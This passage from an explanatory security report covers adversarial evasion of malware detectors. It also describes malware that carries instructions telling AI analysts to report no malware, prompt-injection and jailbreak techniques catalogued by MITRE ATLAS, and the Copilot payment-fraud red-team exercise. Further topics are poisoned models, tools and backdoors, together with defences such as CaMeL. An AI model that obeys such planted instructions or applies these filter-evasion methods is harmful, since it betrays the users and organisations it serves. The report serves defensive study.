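| AMG | EMBER | Directly | 53.84% |
| AMG | MalConv, another open detector | Transfer from EMBER | 11.41% |
| AMG | Commercial antivirus products | Transfer from EMBER | 2.31% on average |
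| MalwareTotal | EMBER | Directly | 98.67% |
| MalwareTotal | Two commercial antivirus products | Directly | 92.63% and 98.52% |

AMG learned to fool EMBER, and little of what it learned carried over to other detectors. But an attacker can buy an antivirus product and practise on it, which is closer to how MalwareTotal worked, so AMG's 2.31% should not reassure a security team much. Learned attacks also aren't always the most effective. Gym-malware, an older generator, was built to learn which changes work best. On one dataset it cut the median number of scanners that flagged a file from 54 to 26, out of 65 on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products. Random changes cut it to 16. A defender should therefore include random changes in any test, especially as they are very easy to produce.

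A different problem with earlier research on Android malware is that the altered malware often doesn't work. Many attacks copied large parts of harmless apps into malicious ones, which then often failed to build or crashed. Scano and colleagues found that most earlier papers checked little more than whether an altered app could be installed and started, so a broken app could count as a successful evasion. Scano and colleagues instead compared each app's logs and its calls to the Android system before and after the change. Even with this stricter check, their attack achieved high evasion rates against four detectors and roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal. So although the older success rates were too high, the detectors were not much safer than those rates implied.

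The same issue affects detectors that monitor what a program does when it runs. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack that alters the sequence of calls a program makes, and 89% of the altered samples kept their original function. If such an attack also fooled the detector with 90% of samples, the share that both kept their function and evaded detection could be between 79% and 89%, depending on how many of the broken samples evaded detection. Studies need to report this combined figure, but many do not.

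The evidence on network intrusion detectors is harder to apply. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* cites research in which practical attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of every model tested, and notes that few researchers have examined why some designs fail worse than others. But *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) finds that many attacks ignore the links between traffic features, and that many black-box attacks assume unlimited queries to the target. An outsider rarely has such access, and may not find out which attempts the detector flagged, because it sends its alerts to the defender.

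### Malware with messages for an AI analyst

Some security teams now ask a language model to read a suspicious program and explain what it does. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware, named Skynet by its author, that contained text telling such a model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Someone uploaded the malware to VirusTotal in early June 2025.

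The attempt failed when Check Point Research gave the malware's code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The test was small, and the malware looked unfinished because it printed the data it had collected instead of sending it anywhere. The case shows that a malware author had the idea, but it isn't evidence of a working attack.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses Mac malware that it links to North Korea with high confidence. The file contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look like part of an AI analysis tool's prompt. They report problems such as a full disk or an expired login token, and are meant to make the model give up. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether any model did. Static scanners on VirusTotal had missed the file, but that isn't evidence that the messages work, because ordinary scanners don't follow written instructions.

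The fake messages are meant to stop the analysis. If the security team's system lets files through when analysis fails, the attacker doesn't need a clean verdict. It is safer to hold such a file for a person to examine. SentinelLABS also advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile data and never as instructions, which is difficult for any filter built on a language model.

### Malware that behaves differently under analysis

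Analysts often run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does. Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (AML.T0097) covers malware that looks for signs of a sandbox and then stops or hides its main functions. Skynet made several of these checks. MITRE labels the technique "realised" and cites the Check Point report in its entry.

Malware may detect that it is in a sandbox and behave harmlessly there. The detection model then receives a record of harmless behaviour and may classify it correctly, in which case making the model more robust won't help. Defenders can make the sandbox look more like an ordinary computer. They can also run the program in several environments and treat any difference in behaviour as suspicious, though this takes more machines and more time per file. Checking for a virtual machine doesn't prove malice, because some legitimate software, such as anti-cheating tools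 in games, does it too. Monitoring real computers can catch behaviour that the sandbox missed, but by then the malware is already running.

### Training a more robust model

In adversarial training, developers search for changes that make the model misclassify its training examples, then train it on the altered examples with the correct labels. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, calls this one of the few defences that have consistently held up in experiments. MITRE includes adversarial training under Predictive AI Model Hardening (AML.M0003).

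Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mainly because developers have to repeat the search for adversarial examples throughout training. The search is harder for malware because each altered program should still work. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary files. Its central weakness, according to Brink, van Stijn and colleagues' review *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, is that developers have to choose training examples that represent future attacks, and nobody knows what all of those will be. The review did not test the defences itself. A model trained on files with added strings may still fail when an attacker rewrites the program's instructions. Regular retraining helps, but it gives attackers repeated chances to poison the data. In Košťál and Jureček's experiments, mislabelled adversarial files making up 0.5% of the training data raised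 the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%.

MITRE's entry also recommends defensive distillation, which trains a model on another model's probability scores. Defenders shouldn't rely on it, because Carlini and Wagner showed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) that stronger attacks defeat it.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. One common method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyse in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each one, and takes the majority verdict. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model classifies a noisy copy as harmful. If p is above one half, the majority verdict stays the same for every change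 smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is a straight-line distance between feature vectors.

The linear detector provides a check on the formula. With σ = 0.5, about 90.5% of noisy copies of (1, 0, 1) score above zero. Since Φ⁻¹(0.905) is about 1.31, R is about 0.65. The true straight-line distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.5 / √5.25, which is also about 0.65. (The earlier figure of 0.43 is smaller because it limits each feature separately, which allows a larger change overall.)

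Smoothing is slow because the defender has to classify many noisy copies of every file to estimate p. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides information that the model needs. The guarantee is also poorly suited to malware, because an attacker who adds a large block of harmless material may move the features far beyond R, and random noise makes little sense for yes-or-no features. The certificate covers the majority verdict whether or not it is correct, so it can certify the "harmless" label on malware.

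Another approach limits how fast the score can change as the input changes. If an input change of length d can never lower the score by more than L × d, no change shorter than s(x) / L can reach the boundary. Brink and colleagues consider Parseval networks, which use a limit of this kind during training, promising but computationally demanding.

A guarantee based on what attackers can do to files would be more useful. For example, if the linear detector had no negative weights, adding features could never lower its score. The attacker would have to remove features instead, which is more likely to break the malware. But the detector could no longer use the second feature to recognise harmless files, so it would probably produce more false alarms.

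### Ensembles, restored inputs and attack detectors

An ensemble (AML.M0006) combines the verdicts of several models. If three models each missed 10% of attacks independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. But attackers can make the failures coincide by searching for a change that fools every model. MITRE therefore recommends models with different designs, features or training, combined so that fooling one isn't enough to change the verdict. Cylance's product used an ensemble, with unusual design choices for recognising trusted software, and one set of strings was enough to evade it. Running several models also takes more computing power, and a rule that blocks a file when any one of them flags it will cause more false alarms.

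Some defences also switch between detection models. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes StratDef, which varies how the defender builds and selects models so that the attacker is less certain what to target. An attacker can respond by looking for a change to the input that fools most of the models.

Input restoration (AML.M0010) is meant to remove the attacker's change before the model reads the input. For images, Brink and colleagues describe reducing the number of colours and smoothing the differences between pixels, but warn that such steps can also remove useful information. Programs are harder to restore because rounding off their bytes may stop them working. A detector could ignore material that a program never uses, but deciding what a program will use is difficult, and an attacker can make junk look necessary.

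A defender can also detect adversarial inputs and block them (AML.M0015). One method compares the model's verdicts on an input before and after restoration, since a large difference suggests tampering. But an attacker can try to find an input that fools both this test and the original model. Monitoring a series of queries may be more promising. *EGAMA-RC* describes MalProtect, a defence against query attacks that combines several signs of an attack instead of relying on how similar or unusual the queries are. Such a defence works only if the attacker experiments on the real service rather than a stand-in.

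### Limiting what attackers can learn

Withholding confidence scores (AML.M0002) makes an attacker's progress harder to measure, but it doesn't stop black-box generators, which Košťál and Jureček define as relying only on a harmful-or-harmless verdict. Honest customers also lose scores they might use to decide which alerts to check first.

MITRE recommends query limits (AML.M0004) for each user, key, organisation and device, with long-term quotas as well as short-term caps, because a patient attacker can stay under an hourly limit for weeks. Attackers may still rotate accounts or use stolen ones. Limits also restrict honest customers with many files, and they have become less effective as attacks have come to need fewer queries. Scano and colleagues report high evasion rates after a few queries.

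MITRE also suggests keeping models off edge devices, such as customers' laptops and phones, and running them in the cloud (AML.M0017). The Cylance case supports this, because the researchers found the bias by taking apart the product's engine and model. MITRE advises moving the calculation of features to the cloud too, because knowing how a detector prepares its inputs helps an attacker even without the model. However, customers then have to upload their files, which may be confidential, and computers without a connection lose their protection. An attacker can also still query the cloud service or train a substitute model.

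### Why tests need an adaptive attacker

A new defence can look much stronger than it is if developers test it only against old attacks, not an adaptive attacker. Suppose the defender of the linear detector adds input restoration by rounding every feature to the nearest whole number. The earlier attack moved (1, 0, 1) to about (0.57, 0.43, 0.57). Rounding restores the original input and its score of 1.5, so the defence appears to work perfectly.

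An attacker who knows about the rounding lowers the first feature to 0.49 and leaves the others alone. The feature rounds to 0, the score falls to −0.5, and the file goes undetected. The defence raised the necessary change only from 0.43 to just over 0.5, far short of the complete protection that the first test suggested.

Rounding also hides the gradient. Small changes usually have no effect on a rounded number, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in and stops, even though the boundary is close. This kind of defence is known as gradient masking. Brink and colleagues report that researchers have developed attacks that get round it, and that an attacker can also avoid the problem by working on a substitute model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences even though their designers had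 tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

In its description of input restoration, MITRE recommends testing against adaptive attackers. Its descriptions of model hardening, ensembles and adversarial-input detection don't include this advice, but the same reasoning applies to them. The CERT Coordination Center recommends testing with published attack toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox. This is a sensible minimum, particularly because MITRE warns that attackers can use these toolkits too, but their standard attacks aren't adapted to a newly built defence.

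In a good test, the attackers have the defence's code and enough time to design a new attack against it. The testers should increase the permitted change and check that more attacks succeed. If very large changes fail, the attack is probably faulty, because a large enough change could make almost any feature vector look harmless. The results should include the detection rate on the same files before and after the attack, the share of altered files that still work, and the false alarm rate. Developers need to repeat the test after retraining, since the new model may have different weaknesses.

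## Hidden instructions and the filters around language models

Whoever wrote the Mac malware hoped that a language model analysing the file would obey the fake system messages in it. MITRE calls this technique LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). ATLAS doesn't list it under Defence Evasion, but several techniques that are listed there help an injection get past a filter or stop a user from noticing its effects.

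### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

When a customer writes to the insurer's claims assistant, a program joins the developer's standing instructions, the customer's message and any policy documents it has fetched into one text. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The program usually puts markers between the parts, and developers train the model to give the standing instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens and the priority is only a learned tendency, so nothing in the model's design prevents it from following an instruction in a policy document.

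Databases had a similar weakness when programs built commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model has no equally firm separation, because it processes instructions and documents in the same way.

MITRE distinguishes three forms of injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. An indirect injection arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a website. A triggered injection takes effect in response to a user's action or some other event. MITRE labels only the direct form "realised", although at least one malware author has tried the indirect form, in the Skynet malware.

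Injections also differ in their aim. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates attacks on an agent's control flow, which make it do a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which feed it false content while it does the right one. A control-flow attack might make the claims assistant email out a customer list. A data-flow attack might give it the wrong bank account for a payment someone had requested. A filter that looks for commands may miss the false account number, because the number isn't a command.

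### Where the filters sit

MITRE's entry for Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) describes filters at several points between the user, the model and its tools. A filter at any of these points will miss some attacks, and which ones it misses depends on its position.

| Position | What a filter there can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Injections, jailbreak attempts, forbidden topics, unusual length | Instructions that arrive later in a document |
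| Retrieved documents | Untrusted sources, hidden instructions, private data | A false statement that contains no instruction |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments and permissions, and what it returns | A permitted payment to the wrong account |
| Model's answer | Harmful content, passwords, unsupported claims | Anything a tool has already done |

The gap in the last row is serious for agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe attacks that change which tools an agent picks but leave its written answer harmless, so a filter on the answer does not detect them. They compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI and did not measure how often such attacks succeed, but the reasoning is sound. An insurer that filters only the assistant's replies could miss a fraudulent payment.

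Some filters are fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools. These give the same result every time, but an attacker can avoid a list of forbidden phrases by rewording the instruction. Other filters are classifiers or language models, which can recognise an instruction in new wording. But attackers can address instructions to a filter built on a language model, as Skynet's author did with AI analysts.

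ATLAS also has two mitigations meant to change how the model itself behaves. Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) are instructions in the prompt, for example to treat retrieved documents as untrusted data. They are easy to add, but they reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the attack. MITRE considers them most effective when paired with guardrails. Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) means training a model to follow chosen goals and rules, which for an agent includes staying within its assigned task. Training can make a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but it can't guarantee that the model will refuse. MITRE also warns that later fine-tuning can remove what the model learned, so if the insurer trains a purchased model further on its own claims, it should repeat the security tests.

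### The assumptions that attackers exploit

LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) hides instructions from a person or a filter while leaving them readable to the model. For example, an email can contain text in the same colour as its background, so the recipient doesn't see it but the model still receives it. Attackers can also put instructions in an image, in a file's metadata or in an encoding that the filter doesn't decode. Defenders can give the filter exactly what the model will receive, after decoding it and extracting any text from images. They can also remove text that a person couldn't see. These steps require more processing, and some invisible text is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

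Plain wording can also disguise an instruction. MITRE records an exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's emails and files. Researchers phrased an injection as ordinary business text to evade Microsoft's classifier for such attacks. Decoding and cleaning the text would not have helped because the injection was not encoded.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples, but the examples can't cover every way of asking. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) exploits these gaps. The approaches MITRE lists include role-play, fictional settings, translation and slow escalation over many messages, and attackers can automate the search for wording that works. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead retrain it to stop refusing. The original service's filters then offer no protection, because the attacker runs the altered copy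 elsewhere.

The group Storm-2139 used customers' exposed credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and sold access to it. According to MITRE's account, the group kept rewording blocked prompts to get round the filters, and its customers produced abusive images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Each refusal helped the attackers work out what to change, much as a malware detector's verdict does. Suspending accounts does little against a group with more stolen credentials.

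**Delayed instructions.** Some agents cannot use certain tools during a turn (one message and the agent's response to it) in which they have read untrusted content. In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), an attacker gets round this restriction by writing an injected instruction that takes effect in a later turn. Suppose the claims assistant reads a customer's attachment, and the payment tool is off for that turn. When the customer writes again without a new attachment, the tool comes back on, although the attachment's text is still in the conversation. The weakness is that developers lift the restriction when the turn ends. In AML.M0030, MITRE advises limiting tools once untrusted data enters the model's context (everything the model can currently read), and does not say that the limit should end with the turn.

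**False entries in a document store.** A program normally puts markers between the items a document store returns before passing them to the model. In False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), the attacker writes one item whose text imitates these markers, so that the model reads part of it as a second document. The attacker may also be able to invent a title, author and date for this document. MITRE says this nesting gets past data-monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly, since the store contains only the item around it. The program that builds the prompt can remove imitation markers or use random ones, as OpenClaw does. But a model may still accept a good imitation that lacks the exact marker, because it has only learned what documents tend to look like.

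People tend to trust an answer more if it names a source. LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) covers injections that exploit this trust by changing an answer's tone, links, suggested actions or document details. Its sub-technique Citations (AML.T0067.000) includes invented references, references to the wrong document, and correct references to a document the attacker supplied.

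A reference to an attacker's text is hardest to catch when it is accurate. Some guardrails check whether an answer agrees with its sources, and an answer copied faithfully from an attacker's email would pass if the email counted as a source. The user therefore needs to know who wrote the source. The application can display the author from its own records instead of letting the model write the citation, although a user in a hurry may not look.

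### The Copilot payment-fraud exercise

In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity combined several of these techniques against Microsoft 365 Copilot. They tried to make Copilot give the attacker's bank details to an employee who asked for a supplier's. This was a red-team exercise, so the transfer at the end is hypothetical. The table condenses MITRE's 14-step account of the attack and adds controls in the last column.

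| What the researchers did | ATLAS techniques | Control that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Found that Copilot indexes every email in an inbox, even unopened ones | AML.T0064 | Leaving outside senders' email out of the index, or labelling it |
| Questioned Copilot to learn the markers and function names it used | AML.T0069.000, AML.T0069.001 | Markers that change with each request |
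| Wrote text to match a question about bank details, and tested instructions on a separate instance of Copilot | AML.T0065, AML.T0066 | None on the victim's side |
| Emailed the text to an employee, with the malicious part disguised | AML.T0068, AML.T0093 | A filter on incoming email |
| Left the email in the document store, ready for Copilot to retrieve | AML.T0070 | A later scan of stored items |
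| Made the email look like an extract from a real document | AML.T0071 | Document boundaries that an email's text cannot imitate |
| Made Copilot ignore other sources and cite the email in its usual style | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053, AML.T0067.000 | A citation written by the application that shows the outside sender |
| Could have received the employee's transfer | AML.T0048.000 | Confirming new bank details with the supplier by telephone |

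A filter on incoming email is the most obvious control, but the researchers could practise on their own instance of Copilot until they had wording that worked. Controls based on where the email came from would have been harder to defeat, because the company's mail system could usually tell that the message came from outside, however the researchers worded it. But excluding all outside email from the index would have made Copilot much less useful, since employees often need to search for what customers and suppliers have sent them. Labelling outside email would have reduced Copilot's usefulness less, but it relied on employees to notice the label.

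The employee, not Copilot, would have made the transfer after reading a false answer, so a filter on payment tools would have had nothing to check. The telephone call to the supplier is particularly valuable because it works even if every control around the model has failed. Microsoft said at the time that it was investigating and improving its protections, so the exercise is not evidence of how Copilot behaves today.

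### How well filters perform

A filter can miss an attack or block a harmless message, so evaluating it requires both error rates. Suppose the claims assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will block 9 or 10 attacks and about 100 harmless messages, so roughly nine in ten blocked messages will be harmless. A persistent attacker is also more likely to succeed than the 95% catch rate suggests. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal should do better.

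In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters on the inputs and outputs of one of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly meant to block help with chemical and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These results are good, but they cover a narrow set of topics. People also adapted to the filters, and four participants got through all eight levels of a public challenge that Anthropic ran afterwards.

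Tests of prompt injection often use AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks, such as handling emails and bank payments, with injections planted in the data. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a detector for malicious prompts together with a second model that checks whether an agent's reasoning has drifted from the user's goal. With both in place, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed also fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

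Results on one test set may not carry over to another. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) summarises research in which filters' performance varied greatly with the style of jailbreak. On kinds of data absent from the detectors' training, simple methods sometimes matched or beat the most advanced ones, which suggests that some detectors had learned the peculiarities of their training data. The review also covers a Chinese benchmark that exposed weaknesses English tests had missed, so an insurer with customers in several languages should test in all of them.

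Srivastava and colleagues also warn that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They recommend repeating the tests and using prompts that suit the application. For example, a bank would learn little about whether an attacker could get at customers' accounts from its assistant's refusal to discuss weapons.

Filters perform much worse when attackers adapt. Srivastava and colleagues report research in which disguised characters and other alterations got past some widely deployed filters in up to 100% of attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Figures from fixed test sets are therefore best read as measuring protection against known attacks and attackers who make little effort. Filters are still worth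 having because they stop a lot of abuse cheaply, but an agent that can make payments needs protection that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### Designs that limit what injected text can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will reach the model and restrict what they can achieve. The simplest version is to check the arguments that the agent passes to a tool in every call. MITRE recommends doing this outside the agent (AML.M0033), so that an injection that has manipulated the model cannot also switch off the check. One of MITRE's case studies involves agents built with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for AI applications. A search tool ran part of its argument as program code, so researchers could use an injected prompt to execute their own code. A check that accepted only ordinary search terms would probably have prevented this.

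Checking arguments takes little effort when a tool accepts a date or one of a few fixed options. It's harder for the body of an email, where almost any text could be legitimate. A format check also can't establish whether a value is true, since a fraudster's account number has the same format as anybody else's. Nguyen and colleagues add that in systems with several agents, one agent may build an argument from untrusted data and another may use it without any information about its source.

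The system can deal with this by tracking the origin of data. The claims assistant would mark everything from a customer's attachment and keep the payment tool off while marked text remained in the conversation. It would also have to mark any summary or saved memory based on the attachment. This would stop a delayed instruction from triggering the payment tool later in the conversation. But customers send attachments all the time, so the payment tool would soon be off in most conversations. MITRE suggests asking users for confirmation as an alternative to blocking, but people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

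Marking individual values is less restrictive than marking a whole conversation. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that marks individual values. CaMeL uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails and other untrusted content but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

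Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to pay the repair bill in a customer's latest email. The plan would be to fetch the email, have the second model extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Instructions hidden in the email can't add another step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email.

The email can still contain a false account number. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the plan but may not protect the data that a correctly chosen tool receives. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and these records, then allows or refuses the call. The insurer's policy could permit payments only to accounts in its own register of repairers, so an account number from an email would fail the check regardless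 of what the email said.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", though Debenedetti and colleagues report that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These percentages can't be compared directly with LlamaFirewall's because the agents used different models. The more important difference is that an attacker may find wording that LlamaFirewall's detectors miss, but rewording an email doesn't change CaMeL's record of where the account number came from.

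CaMeL's protection depends on its policies, which somebody has to write for every tool that matters. If a policy omits one payment route, that route stays open, and an overly strict policy blocks legitimate work. The policies also run only when the agent is about to call a tool, by which time it may already have taken steps that are hard to undo. *CaMeLoT* proposes adding temporal logic, a formal way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

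Some useful tasks don't fit CaMeL's design well. If the claims handler says "do whatever the customer asks in this email", the first model can't write a full plan without knowing what the email says. Letting it read the email would remove the protection. CaMeL also offers less protection when people act on its answers themselves. In the Copilot exercise, the employee asked for bank details and would have received some, so a policy on payments would not have applied. The insurer would need a separate policy on which sources may supply bank details shown on screen.

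CaMeL also has to be built into the agent from the start, and a company that buys a finished assistant usually can't rebuild it around two models and an interpreter. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor that borrows CaMeL's division of roles, with one reading the untrusted content and the other deciding whether to raise an alarm. This might be easier to add to a purchased product, but its protection would again depend on a model's judgement. For payments, the company can get a firmer limit by putting the check in its own payment system, which can refuse an unregistered account whether an agent or an employee makes the request.

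## Malicious models and tools that pass supply-chain checks

Like most teams in its position, the insurer probably built the claims assistant by downloading a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face, adding tools that other people wrote, and training the model further on its own data. Whoever published the model or tools could have put something harmful in them before the insurer had any filters in place. MITRE calls this Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115) and labels it "realised".

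An artefact normally passes several checks before production. A developer checks the name, publisher and download count, and the registry scans the file. A careful company also verifies a signature and tests the artefact's behaviour. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes a final approval gate that combines automated performance tests with a manual review. Malicious artefacts get through because each check examines only one property.

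| Check | What it inspects | What it can miss | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and publisher | The label and the account behind it | A lookalike, or a new owner of an old name | Impersonation (AML.T0073), Masquerading (AML.T0074) |
| Popularity | Downloads, stars and the developer's history | Harm that no user has noticed, or that arrives in the next version | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) |
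| File scan | Known malware and dangerous functions | Code in a file that the scanner cannot fully read | Corrupt AI Model (AML.T0076) |
| Signature | Whether the file is the one the signer signed | A dishonest signer or a stolen signing key | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) |
| Behavioural test | Results on the inputs that testers chose | Behaviour that appears only on other inputs | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |

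### Names and reputations

One upload can combine Impersonation with Masquerading. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes mcp-server-postgres, a package on the JavaScript registry npm. It imitated an official tool that connects agents to a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agent tools, but its name lacked the official publisher's prefix. The fake sent information about the computer to an outside server as soon as anyone installed it, so testing it after installation would have been too late.

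MITRE warns that when a publisher deletes or renames an account on a model registry, an attacker may be able to register the old name. Systems that still request the model by that name then fetch the attacker's file. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned Hugging Face names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud model catalogues still used, and ran their own code on the services that deployed the models. Datasets that consist of links have a similar weakness. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes attackers buying expired web domains and putting malicious content at addresses that a dataset's users already trust.

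Reputation Inflation is harder to spot because the evidence of popularity is real. The attacker uses an established account, publishes useful software and waits for other projects to depend on it. The attacker can then carry out a rug pull by releasing a malicious update. This works because, as MITRE notes, teams tend to examine a component most closely when they first consider adopting it.

An update can be malicious even when its publisher is honest. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of an MCP server published under the name of Postman, which makes software development tools. Checking the publisher's name would not have exposed them, because the name was correct. The entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a campaign in which attackers compromised packages from well-known publishers.

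### The postmark-mcp email tool

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a developer called phanpak uploaded a package named postmark-mcp to npm on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later. That version blind-copied every email sent through the tool to the developer's address. The rest was a copy of Postmark's genuine code, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the change took one line.

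The security company Koi found the malicious package when its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious the next day. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed continued to forward mail.

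The scale is uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the tool and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails daily. Koi calls this a guess. Download counts also don't reliably show how many people use the tool, since automated systems fetch packages too.

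Koi says the developer earned trust over fifteen harmless versions and then betrayed it, and Postmark gives a similar account. That is hard to believe, because ThaiCERT's dates leave only two days for all fifteen versions. The borrowed name probably mattered more, since Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm and anyone searching there would have found no official package to compare with the fake. The fake's developer also had a real history on npm, with 31 other packages. The case is therefore a better example of impersonation than of a slow rug pull, although the update did turn a harmless package into a malicious one.

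A behavioural test could easily have missed the change, because version 1.0.16 would have passed a test that asked the agent to send a message and checked that it arrived. MITRE classifies the case as a form of tool poisoning that changes a tool's program code (AML.T0110.001). The attack doesn't require the model to read or follow a malicious instruction, so a prompt-injection filter has nothing to detect. But comparing the code in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have revealed the new line, and the company's mail records would have shown an extra recipient.

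Attackers can also poison a tool's description (AML.T0110.000), which an agent reads when choosing a tool. MITRE points out that the agent need not call the malicious tool. If the descriptions of several tools are in the model's context together, instructions in one can change how the agent uses another. Reviewers should read the full description that the model receives, which may be longer than the version shown on screen.

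### Model files that run code

Many Python programs save models in the pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a model from an untrusted pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code before the model is used.

On 6 February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found malicious code in two models on Hugging Face, neither of which the platform had marked as unsafe. Loading the code would have opened a connection to a fixed internet address and let whoever controlled that address run commands on the victim's computer.

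Hugging Face used Picklescan, which looked for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs gives two reasons why it missed the malicious models. First, the uploader had compressed them in an unusual format, which was probably why the scanner did not flag them. Second, the pickle files inside were broken. In tests with its own harmless samples, ReversingLabs found that Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error on a broken file without warning about the dangerous functions in it. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code, which was near the start, would have run before Python reached the broken part. MITRE calls this use of broken files Corrupt AI Model.

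ReversingLabs found the models because its scanner flags model files that can run code, start other programs or open network connections. It reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells the scanner, but Hugging Face's response supports it.

The incident was small. ReversingLabs thought the two models looked like trials of a new method, and they didn't imitate a popular model. Their unusual compression also stopped PyTorch, which normally loads such files, from opening them with its standard function, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. The scanner's weakness was more serious than these two files. ReversingLabs also cites work by Checkmarx, another security company, which found functions that could run code and were missing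 from Picklescan's list. As with a failed AI analysis, a company should hold back a file that produces a scanner error until somebody has looked at it.

### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

A model can be harmful without containing any malicious code. An attacker who alters its weights or training data can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger therefore give normal results.

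Suppose a phrase that appears in one customer message in 100,000 makes the claims assistant approve a false claim. The insurer tests the model on 10,000 typical messages. The chance that the phrase appears in the test at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Even then the insurer might not notice. If the model is normally right 90% of the time, the testers already expect about 1,000 mistakes, and one more won't stand out. The attacker has no such difficulty, because they know the phrase and can put it in a claim.

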